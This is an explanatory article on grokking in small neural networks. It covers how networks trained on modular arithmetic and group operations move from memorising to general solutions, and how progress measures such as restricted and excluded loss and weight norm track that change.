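# Measuring how a network moves from a memorising to a general solution during grokking

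## Grokking and the problem of seeing progress inside a network

Grokking occurs when a neural network soon answers its training examples correctly but fails on other examples for a long time before it begins to answer those correctly too, with no change in the data or the training procedure. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights in a long series of small steps.

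Researchers mostly study grokking in small networks on tasks with a known rule, where they can distinguish a memorising solution (weights that give the right answers on the training examples without computing the rule) from a general solution (weights that compute the rule, and so also give the right answers on other examples). The plateau is the period between when the network fits the training data and when its test accuracy rises. Accuracy is almost constant during this period, so researchers have to look at the weights to tell whether a general solution is forming gradually or has not begun to form.

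### The first report

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its name. An earlier version was presented at a workshop in 2021. Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. They used tables of operations that combine two symbols into a third, such as addition, division or the composition of permutations. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on part of a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest.

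The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used division modulo 97, with half of all pairs for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Loss on the held-out pairs rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by that measure the network got steadily worse for most of the plateau.

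The time to generalise depended on the amount of training data. For the composition of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, using one percent less data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With much more data, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together, so there was little grokking. On some operations, the networks only memorised the training data. No network generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

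Later work found grokking in more tasks and models, and also found it easier to eliminate. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. On addition modulo 97, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports it only within a narrow range of regularisation, the part of training that discourages large or complicated weights. Claims about "grokking networks" therefore apply to networks under particular settings.

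### Modular addition

Most of the studies that examine the weights use modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. To add modulo 5, one adds the two numbers, divides by 5 and keeps the remainder, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The small table below shows all 25 pairs, split for illustration into fifteen for training and ten for testing, with the test answers in parentheses.

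| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1) | 2 | 3 | (4) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (3) | 4 | (0) |
| 2 | (2) | 3 | 4 | (0) | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | (4) | 0 | 1 | (2) |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | (1) | (2) | 3 |

A network that has only stored the fifteen training answers can only guess the other ten, and would get about one in five right. Real experiments use larger tables. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, where chance accuracy is below 1%. Their networks fitted the training pairs quickly but took around 10,000 steps to generalise.

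The steps such a network takes to produce an answer are easiest to follow in an even smaller network. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 24 neurons that does addition modulo 67. It holds a column of 24 numbers for each possible input and another for each possible answer. Given a and b, the network adds their two input columns and replaces every negative entry with zero. It then multiplies the result entry by entry with each of the 67 answer columns and sums the products for each column. These 67 sums are the logits, and the network predicts the answer with the highest one.

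Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number for how badly the network is doing. The usual choice here is cross-entropy. If $z_j$ is the logit for answer $j$ and $c$ is the correct answer, the loss on one example is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. For arithmetic modulo 113, a network that assigns equal probability to every answer has a loss of about 4.7, and the loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct answer approaches one. Accuracy is much coarser because it depends only on which logit is highest. The correct answer's logit can rise from fiftieth place to second without changing accuracy.

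Most of these experiments add weight decay, a term that shrinks every weight a little at each step. In the common form the update is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,g,$$

where $g$ is the adjustment that reduces the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Power and colleagues in most of their runs, and Nanda and colleagues in their main one, set $\eta$ to 0.001 and $\lambda$ to 1. Each step then multiplies every weight by 0.999, and a weight that the loss did nothing to maintain would shrink to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

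Weight decay often matters for grokking, but it does not explain every case. In the experiments of Power and colleagues, it more than halved the data that networks needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes they tried. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation. But the famous division run used no weight decay, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) reports a small network, with a squared-error loss, that groks at about the same step with or without it.

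### Why fitting the data does not fix the weights

Each setting of the 24-neuron network's 3,216 weights is a point in weight space, with the weights as its coordinates. A training run traces a path through this space. The network's behaviour is the full table of logits it produces for all 4,489 input pairs, and function space is the set of all possible behaviours. Each point in weight space has exactly one behaviour, but many points can share the same one.

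The training data constrain the network's behaviour only on the training pairs. In the table modulo 5, there are 5¹⁰ ways (nearly ten million) to fill the ten gaps left by the fifteen training answers, and only one of them is addition. A network with enough weights could implement any of them. The zero-loss set consists of all the weight settings that fit the training data essentially perfectly ("essentially" because cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero), and it contains both memorising and general solutions. During the plateau the network is already in or very near this set, and the training loss is nearly the same throughout it.

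Experiments show that real networks have this much room. Power and colleagues gave up to 3,000 of their training equations wrong answers, copied from other equations, and every network still reached 100% training accuracy. With up to 1,000 wrong answers, generalisation to the hidden pairs barely declined. Some of these networks must therefore have computed the rule and stored a list of exceptions in the same weights, which makes a strict division between memorising and generalising doubtful.

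It is less settled why training reaches a memorising solution first. One theory, from Pearce and colleagues, is that there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it, so a search with little regularisation is more likely to find a memorising solution. A separate theoretical literature studies what then moves the network along the zero-loss set, focusing mainly on the size of the weights.

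Many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the weights can change without changing what the network does. Reordering the 24 neurons, with each neuron keeping its own incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every logit the same. There are about 6 × 10²³ such orderings, each a different point in weight space. Doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out also leaves the logits the same, because the neuron only replaces negative numbers with zero. Reordering mainly makes it harder to compare two separate runs, since training in small steps is unlikely to carry a network from one ordering to another. Rescaling, however, can happen continuously within a single run, so the weights can move some distance without changing the network's answers.

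A gradual change in the weights can also produce a sudden change in accuracy. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on strings of thirty binary digits, where the answer depended on whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. During training, most weights moved smoothly from the memorising to the general solution. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay had removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits.

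The redundancy can affect training, though, so choosing coordinates that remove it could discard relevant information. Training acts on weights, and two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour can change differently as training continues. Weight decay, for example, pulls harder on the set with larger weights. When Pearce and colleagues directly trained the two weight matrices of a 24-neuron network on modular addition, it did not generalise, even with weight decay. It generalised when they wrote at least one of the matrices as a product of two others, even though multiplying out the product gives an ordinary matrix of the original form. A measure based only on behaviour would miss this difference, while one based only on weights may respond to changes that don't affect any of the network's answers.

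### Progress measures

The standard source for the idea of looking for a better measure than accuracy is *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). They studied sparse parity, in which the input is a string of n bits and the answer is whether an odd number of k particular bits are 1. The network has to find which k bits matter, and knowing only some of them does not help to predict the answer, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. The network still makes progress during the flat stretch, rather than searching blindly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, contains a slight difference between relevant and irrelevant bits from early on, and that training gradually amplifies it. The distance of the weights from their starting values grows while the loss is still flat. They also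 saw grokking with small training sets.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a function of the state of training that predicts how much longer the run needs to converge. They warn that some progress measures are trivial, such as the number of steps so far, which rises steadily and is always available but explains nothing.

Nanda and colleagues require a progress measure to come before the sudden change, vary more smoothly than it does, and have a causal link to it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research that tries to recover the algorithms inside networks, researchers typically analyse the finished mechanism at the end of training, use it to define a measure, and then evaluate that measure on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This gives the measure a clear meaning, but researchers can't use it to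 interpret the middle of a run until the run has finished.

None of these definitions supplies a test that a proposed measure has to pass. Five questions do most of that work.

1. Does the measure move before test accuracy does? The answer depends on where one places the rise. Mehendale and Chopra define the onset as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%, which is clear and easy to reproduce but late. In one of their small networks test accuracy already averaged 37% at step 10,000, and the onset came at about step 12,600. A quantity that first moved at step 11,000 would precede the onset and still give no advance notice of anything. The spacing of checkpoints sets a further limit, since a lead shorter than the gap between two of them is invisible.

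2. Does it stay still in negative controls, the runs that memorise and never generalise? Many quantities drift during training for reasons unrelated to any rule, and the step count rises in every run there is. Mehendale and Chopra trained some networks on randomly shuffled answers, where there is no rule to find, and others with weaker weight decay, which memorised and stopped there. One candidate they tested, a score for how periodic the neurons' responses are, rose before the onset in the networks that grokked. It looked like an early warning until it rose in every network that never grokked as well.

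3. Can one compute it without knowing the final network? The general solution that Nanda and colleagues found builds its answers out of waves of a few frequencies, and one of their measures checks how well a checkpoint performs with those frequencies alone. Other runs settle on other frequencies, so one has to finish the run before one can compute the measure. That is no objection to it as an explanation of a completed run, but it rules out use as a forecast, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict in advance when the change will come.

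4. Does changing it change the outcome? Two quantities can move in a fixed order in every run because a third one drives both. Only an intervention can separate these cases, and interventions are rarely clean. Mehendale and Chopra wanted to know whether grokking comes sooner in networks with simpler weight matrices, and imposed the simplicity by writing a matrix as a product of two thinner ones. Writing it as a product alters the speed of training by itself. Against an ordinary network the simpler matrices would have appeared to help, and against a network with a full-size product they did not. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, changed weight decay for a short time and then restored it, which shifted the time of generalisation. That is evidence about weight decay, and it becomes evidence about some other measure only if the measure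 moved too.

5. Does it work on another task? Lin and Wang carried several known measures over to a task where the network has to judge whether two numbers are both even or both odd. The plateau in their example run lasted about 9,000 passes through the training data. The measure based on a restricted set of frequencies began to fall only about 50 passes before the test loss did, the movement of the weights levelled off early, and a third measure changed at the same time as the test loss. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the task, and concedes that they are harder to interpret in terms of what the network computes. A change of random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, is a milder version of the same test, and findings fail that one too. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes three apparent discoveries from single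 runs, among them that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking. All three disappeared when the experiment covered many seeds.

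## Measuring a network against the algorithm it ends up with

Researchers know in detail what a general solution to modular addition looks like. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm a fully trained transformer uses, then measured how much of it each earlier checkpoint contained. Their measures make sense only if you know the algorithm.

### Addition by rotation

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let

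$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}.$$

The number $a$ then has the angle $w_k a$, which the network stores as the pair $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. With $k=1$, successive numbers sit next to each other like the hours on a clock. With $k=2$, each number is two places further round than the one before it. Adding $P$ to a number turns the angle through $k$ full circles, back to where it started, so numbers with the same remainder on division by $P$ share a point on the circle.

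Adding two numbers now means adding two angles. Write $\alpha$ for the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ for the angle of $b$. The network holds only sines and cosines, so it needs the standard identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

It then has to turn the resulting angle back into a number. For each possible answer $c$, with the angle $\gamma = w_k c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ as

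$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma.$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. If $P$ is prime, it is below 1 for every other $c$. The values $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants that the output weights can store, so this last step only requires multiplying by constants and adding.

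Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with $k=1$. Each number is 72 degrees further round than the last. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

$$(-0.809)(0.309) - (-0.588)(-0.951) = -0.809,$$

$$(-0.588)(0.309) + (-0.809)(-0.951) = 0.588.$$

The angle with a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 is 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. The table shows the score of each candidate answer for $k=1$, for $k=2$, and for the two added together.

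| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| $k=2$ | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, with a margin of 0.69 over the highest-scoring wrong answers. Every frequency peaks at the correct answer, but the highest-scoring wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding a second frequency widens the margin to 2.5.

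A larger modulus makes this more important. Nanda and colleagues give the example of frequency 14 modulo 113, where an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. With equal weight on the five frequencies that their main network uses, the correct answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 about 1.4, and one wrong by 16 about 2.6.

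The hardest step for a network is multiplying $\cos(w_k a)$ by $\cos(w_k b)$, since both factors depend on the input. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much to take from each position of the input, can do some of this multiplication because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on the inputs. In the main network, two of the four attention heads (parallel units of this kind) each compute approximate products at a single frequency. The other two mostly enlarge the stored sines and cosines. The layer of neurons that follows completes the products.

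### The evidence in a finished network

The main network of Nanda and colleagues is the one-layer transformer described earlier, which does arithmetic modulo 113 and trains on 30% of all pairs. It represents each number by 128 values and has 512 neurons. They trained it with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately from the loss, and set weight decay to 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each epoch was a single step because every update used all the training pairs.

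The first clue was in the table that turns each number into 128 values. They rewrote its columns in the Fourier basis, as sums of waves over the numbers 0 to 112. There are 56 possible frequencies, and a table with no pattern would contain similar amounts of each. The trained table contained significant amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network made real use of five, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

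The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits use the same five key frequencies. To within 0.55% of their overall size, these weights are a combination of ten waves over the possible answers, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Each wave draws on a particular weighted sum of the neurons. If the network adds by rotation, those sums should equal $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, up to a constant factor. These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in each sum. A sum of the five functions $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, each with one fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variation in about 1.4 million logits.

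A close fit does not show that the network depends on the fitted part. Nanda and colleagues tested for this dependence with ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring how much worse it performed.

| Change to the finished network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons by single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove every frequency from the logits except the five key ones | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
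| Replace the logits by the five fitted cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The last change left the network worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. The fall from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ has no practical effect, since both losses are negligible, but it is striking given how much the ablation removed. The logits for each answer form a grid over all pairs, made up of 12,769 wave components, and the ablated network kept 40 of them.

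Four more networks with other random seeds gave similar results with different key frequencies, three or four in each. Removing the key frequencies raised their test loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. All the networks that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm, including two-layer transformers and networks for the moduli 53 and 109. The fit was sometimes worse, as in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the logits. Other researchers have since found networks that add by a different procedure, so a network can reach high test accuracy on this task without using this algorithm.

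### Restricted and excluded loss

Running the same ablations on earlier checkpoints gives the two main progress measures of Nanda and colleagues.

To compute the restricted loss:

1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs and record the logits.
2. For each possible answer, rewrite its grid of logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.
3. Keep the constant term and the 20 terms from which one can build $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the five key frequencies. (Each frequency needs four products of a sine or cosine of $a$ with a sine or cosine of $b$.) Set all the others to zero.
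4. Turn the remaining waves back into logits and compute the loss.

A low restricted loss means that the waves of the final algorithm, on their own, would already give good answers.

The excluded loss reverses the third step by removing only the key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. This loss should rise only slightly if the network has memorised the pairs, because it then produces its answers by other means, but a network that relies on the algorithm should fail.

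The measurement has to use the training pairs. A memorising network has a high loss on the test pairs with or without the key frequencies, so removing them there would reveal nothing. On the training pairs, memorising and general networks both have a low loss, and their losses differ only when the key frequencies are removed.

Both measures assume that memorised answers are spread thinly across all frequencies, which is reasonable for a simple lookup table. Suppose a table raises the correct logit by the same amount on each training pair (30% of all pairs) and does nothing else. Removing the five key frequencies would lower those logits by only about 3%. But a real network could memorise less evenly, and the measures would then not fully separate the memorising solution from the general one.

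A toy example of addition modulo 5 shows how the measures respond. Suppose the logits are the sum of a wave part and a stored part, and the measures separate the two perfectly. The wave part is the row for $k=1$ in the earlier table, multiplied by some strength. The stored part adds a fixed amount to the logit of one answer, which for the training pair 1 + 1 is the correct answer, 2. For the test pair 3 + 4, whose correct answer is also 2, the stored part raises the logit of 3 instead, because a memorised table interferes with pairs it was not fitted to.

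| Network | Wave strength | Stored amount | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 | 10 | 0.0002 | 10.0 | 1.61 | 0.0002 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 0.0004 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| General | 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.61 |

Guessing evenly among five answers gives a loss of 1.61. The mixed network still gets the test pair wrong, with a logit of 6.5 for the answer 3 and 5 for the correct answer, 2, so its test accuracy is no better than the memorising network's. The restricted loss has nevertheless fallen most of the way, because the wave part alone gives 2 the highest logit. The excluded loss is still small, but it is more than a hundred times higher than before, because half of the network's logit for the correct training answer now comes from the waves.

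Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if everything except the waves were removed, so it can be low while the full network still gives wrong answers. Excluded loss measures how much the network currently depends on the waves to fit the training data.

### Three phases of training

In their main run, Nanda and colleagues found three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
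|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Begins to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting the data without the waves it will later use. During circuit formation, which lasts about 8,000 epochs, it gradually switches to those waves, but the change isn't visible in the training or test loss. The test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, when the network sheds what it had memorised. The total size of the weights falls slowly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. The Gini coefficient, which measures how much a few frequencies dominate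 the weights, rises sharply only during cleanup.

On this account, the general solution is largely in place before the onset of the visible jump, but the remains of the memorised solution interfere with it and keep test accuracy low. Nanda and colleagues found further support for this by keeping only the five key frequencies of the logits at intermediate checkpoints, which gave higher test accuracy than the intact network. The coefficient of each of the five cosines also grew smoothly over training.

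The smooth rise of excluded loss counts against the idea that a network wanders among solutions that fit the training data until it happens on a general one. If networks did this, we would expect the waves to be absent until shortly before the jump. The smooth rise suggests instead that training strengthens something already partly there. Nanda and colleagues speculate that a new network contains weak fragments of many possible circuits. Each fragment is of little use without the others, so training strengthens it slowly at first. As the fragments improve, they make each other more useful, and progress speeds up. The researchers call the evidence for this explanation only suggestive.

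The four other random seeds gave the same order of events but different timing. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup took a different amount of time in each. How quickly a network memorises therefore does not predict when it will generalise, at least in this set-up. The lead of restricted loss over test loss also depends on the task, and was very short on Lin and Wang's even-and-odd task.

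Nanda and colleagues also report a negative control, a network trained without weight decay that never generalised. Its excluded loss did not rise. A measure of the general solution should give this result, although they show only one random seed. A network that used the waves on its training pairs but still failed on the test pairs would be a harder test.

### What the two losses depend on

Calculating either loss requires knowing the key frequencies of the finished network, which affects how one should read the curves. The five key frequencies will tend to show growth over training because they were chosen for their importance at the end. A plot of these five would leave out any other frequencies that grew for a while and then faded.

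Nanda and colleagues mention a way around this in a footnote, which is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. They found that the resulting curves look broadly similar but did not publish them. This version requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves, but not which ones, so one could compute it during training. It would also suit negative controls better, since a network that never generalises may not have any key frequencies to remove.

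Even then, the measure would not predict when the test loss will drop. Restricted loss falls smoothly, and Nanda and colleagues know of no threshold in it that marks the coming drop. In the toy example, the mixed network gets the test pair right once the wave part outweighs the stored part by enough, so a forecast would need to track how fast both parts are changing. Restricted loss tracks only one.

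The restricted and excluded losses also belong more to function space than to weight space, because they can be computed from the table of logits for all pairs alone. Two networks with the same table have the same losses, however different their weights are. This helps when the weights can drift without affecting any answer, as in the rescaling of neurons described earlier, but it also means that the curves do not show which weights are changing or how. Nanda and colleagues make the link to the weights through a separate analysis of the finished network, where the same five frequencies appear in the first and last layers.

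The grid of logits covers all pairs, including the test pairs, so a researcher needs to run the network on every possible input. This is easy with 12,769 pairs, but most real tasks have no complete list of inputs and no known basis in which the solution takes up a few components.

The ablations show that the finished network needs its key frequencies and hardly anything else, but they do not show that the faint waves at epoch 3,000 later cause it to generalise. One could test this by removing those waves from the weights at that point, continuing training and checking whether generalisation is delayed. Nanda and colleagues ablate saved networks but do not resume training from the altered ones.

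### Subtraction

Subtraction should be an easy extension, since $a-b$ is the same as $a+(-b)$ and the network would only have to turn the second number the other way round the circle. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using one-layer transformers modulo 97, again trained on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1. The networks generalised on both operations. The way the numbers enter the network also looked similar, with a few dominant frequencies.

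They then divided the logits into the contributions of the key frequencies, the contributions of the other frequencies, and what remains after subtracting both. The table gives the loss for different combinations of the three.

| Parts of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
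| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except the key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

Another team reproduced the result of Nanda and colleagues on addition. On subtraction, however, restricted loss is about five million times the loss of the intact network. The key frequencies still contribute a great deal, since restricted loss is below the roughly 4.6 that guessing would give, and the network fails badly without them. But the network also depends on the remainder, and restoring it brings the loss almost back to its normal level.

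Judged by its restricted loss alone, a subtraction network's general solution appears far from complete, even though the network has generalised. Furuta and colleagues infer that these networks hold useful information across all frequencies and even in the remainder. They also found what they call dependent frequencies in these networks, but not in those trained on addition. These are not key frequencies, but removing them makes the restricted loss worse.

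This may mean that the networks subtract by a procedure only partly based on the rotations, or that the list of components that suits addition is incomplete for subtraction. The loss table does not distinguish between these explanations. Another experiment suggests that the networks do use different procedures for addition and subtraction. Furuta and colleagues took networks that had already grokked one operation, froze part of their weights and trained the rest on another. The stored representations of the numbers transferred well between addition and subtraction. The frozen inner layers of a subtraction network did not help with any operation, including subtraction itself. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a difference between tasks cannot explain the failure on subtraction.

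In either case, before using restricted loss to follow a run, one should check that it falls to the level of the ordinary test loss by the end. If it does not, the description of the algorithm is incomplete, and the earlier part of the curve has no clear meaning.

Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained to multiply modulo 97 use all frequencies about equally, so there is no short list of key ones. This may be because the frequencies were measured with the numbers in their ordinary order. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents modulo 96. A network that used only a few waves over the exponents would appear to use every frequency when the numbers are listed in ordinary order. For some polynomials, such as $a^2+ab+b^2$, Furuta and colleagues found no clear pattern, and the networks did not generalise from 30% of the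 pairs.

### Other group operations

A more general form of the algorithm shows which waves to look for. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to groups. A group is a set of things that one can combine in pairs and undo, such as the ways of reordering five objects, which combine by doing one after the other. Two of the three authors had also worked on the modular-addition study, so the extension is not an independent replication.

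In place of an angle, each element $g$ of the group has a matrix $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and multiplies them. For each candidate answer $c$, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes $c$ and adds up the diagonal entries, a sum called the trace:

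$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big).$$

When $c$ is the right answer, the two matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so the formula becomes $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. Each frequency $w_k$ corresponds to a different representation.

The main example is S₅, the group of all 120 orderings of five objects. The network had a single layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and was trained on 40% of the pairs of orderings. It used two representations of the group. The sign representation gives an ordering the value +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 otherwise. The standard representation gives each ordering a different 4 × 4 matrix.

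The sign part is simple enough to follow neuron by neuron. Some neurons respond only if both inputs have sign +1, and others only if both have sign −1. Through the output weights, both kinds raise the scores of answers with sign +1. Neurons that respond when the signs differ raise the scores of answers with sign −1. Together, these neurons multiply the two signs, although each one only adds its inputs and replaces negative results with zero.

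The ablation results resembled those for addition. Removing both representations from the logits raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.6, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only the two predicted patterns in the logits lowered the loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues compute restricted and excluded loss by altering the neurons' output, one step before the logits. They keep or remove the part that corresponds to $\rho(ab)$, then compute the logits from the altered output. This measure is closer to the network's inner workings, but it assumes that the memorising solution does not favour the same part of the neurons' output. The three phases appeared again but took longer: memorisation until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000.

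Progress within the circuit-formation phase was uneven. The sign representation appeared around epoch 250, during memorisation. It can't solve the task alone, because 60 of the 120 orderings share each sign. The standard representation, which the final network relies on most, appeared only around epoch 50,000, and quite suddenly, in the first and last layers at about the same time. The network therefore had little of its final circuit for more than half of the circuit-formation phase. With another random seed, the test loss dropped, levelled off while the network learned a further representation around epoch 100,000, and then dropped again, so a single onset would describe that run poorly.

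They then analysed 56 networks, using four random seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. All the networks used the algorithm in some form, but the restricted loss did not always agree with the test loss. On S₅ it was lower than the test loss on average, as one would hope. On addition modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues studied, the transformers had an average restricted loss of 0.02 but a test loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. One transformer trained on addition modulo 118 had a restricted loss of about 1, although it had generalised almost perfectly.

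The gap modulo 113 is surprising, because keeping only the key frequencies had improved the original networks on the same task. Applying the restriction at the neurons instead of the logits may explain some of the gap. The list of key representations could also be too short, since it depends on a threshold. Restricted loss depends on where in the network one applies the restriction, so values from different studies are not directly comparable.

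The number of key frequencies also varied. Modulo 113, the transformers used three or four, while the networks without attention used between 10 and 15. In 50 further runs on S₅ that differed only in the random seed, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more or different ones. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Nobody can yet predict from the task and architecture which key components a network will learn, so a researcher has to identify them afresh in every run.

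## Weight norm and movement among solutions that fit the training data

Unlike restricted and excluded loss, the size of the weights is a measure that a researcher can compute at any checkpoint of any network, without knowing the final algorithm. The usual measure is the weight norm, the distance of the network's point in weight space from zero:

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2}.$$

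Nanda and colleagues saw the weight norm fall during circuit formation and cleanup. According to several theories, this fall causes grokking. In these theories, the network moves slowly through the zero-loss set during the plateau, from a memorising solution with large weights to a general solution with smaller ones.

### Starting with weights that are too large

In an early version of this idea, Liu and colleagues trained networks at fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every training step, and recorded the final training and test losses. Training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, high at very small norms and close to zero above some point. When training data are scarce, test loss is U-shaped, and it is lowest in a middle range of norms called the "Goldilocks zone".

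A network that starts above this range soon fits the training data with large weights. The training loss then has almost no slope left, so weight decay does nearly all the remaining work. If it acts alone, the norm shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to fall from a starting value $w_0$ to a critical value $w_c$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With the step size of 0.0003 that Liu and colleagues used, halving the norm would take about 77,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.03 and about 2,300 at a weight decay of 1.

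One experiment trained a small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. At this size, the network never generalised without weight decay. When its starting weights were half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every weight decay setting.

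Larger starting weights also produced grokking on images of handwritten digits, after Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Networks grok on arithmetic tasks from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues explain this by a critical norm that depends on how the network represents the numbers. A network with unrelated representations of $p$ numbers has to learn on the order of $p^2$ separate sums, while one with orderly representations has to learn only about $p$ and can do so with smaller weights. Ordinary starting weights are therefore too large for the orderly representation. Holding the norm at a small value nearly eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task, which supports this explanation.

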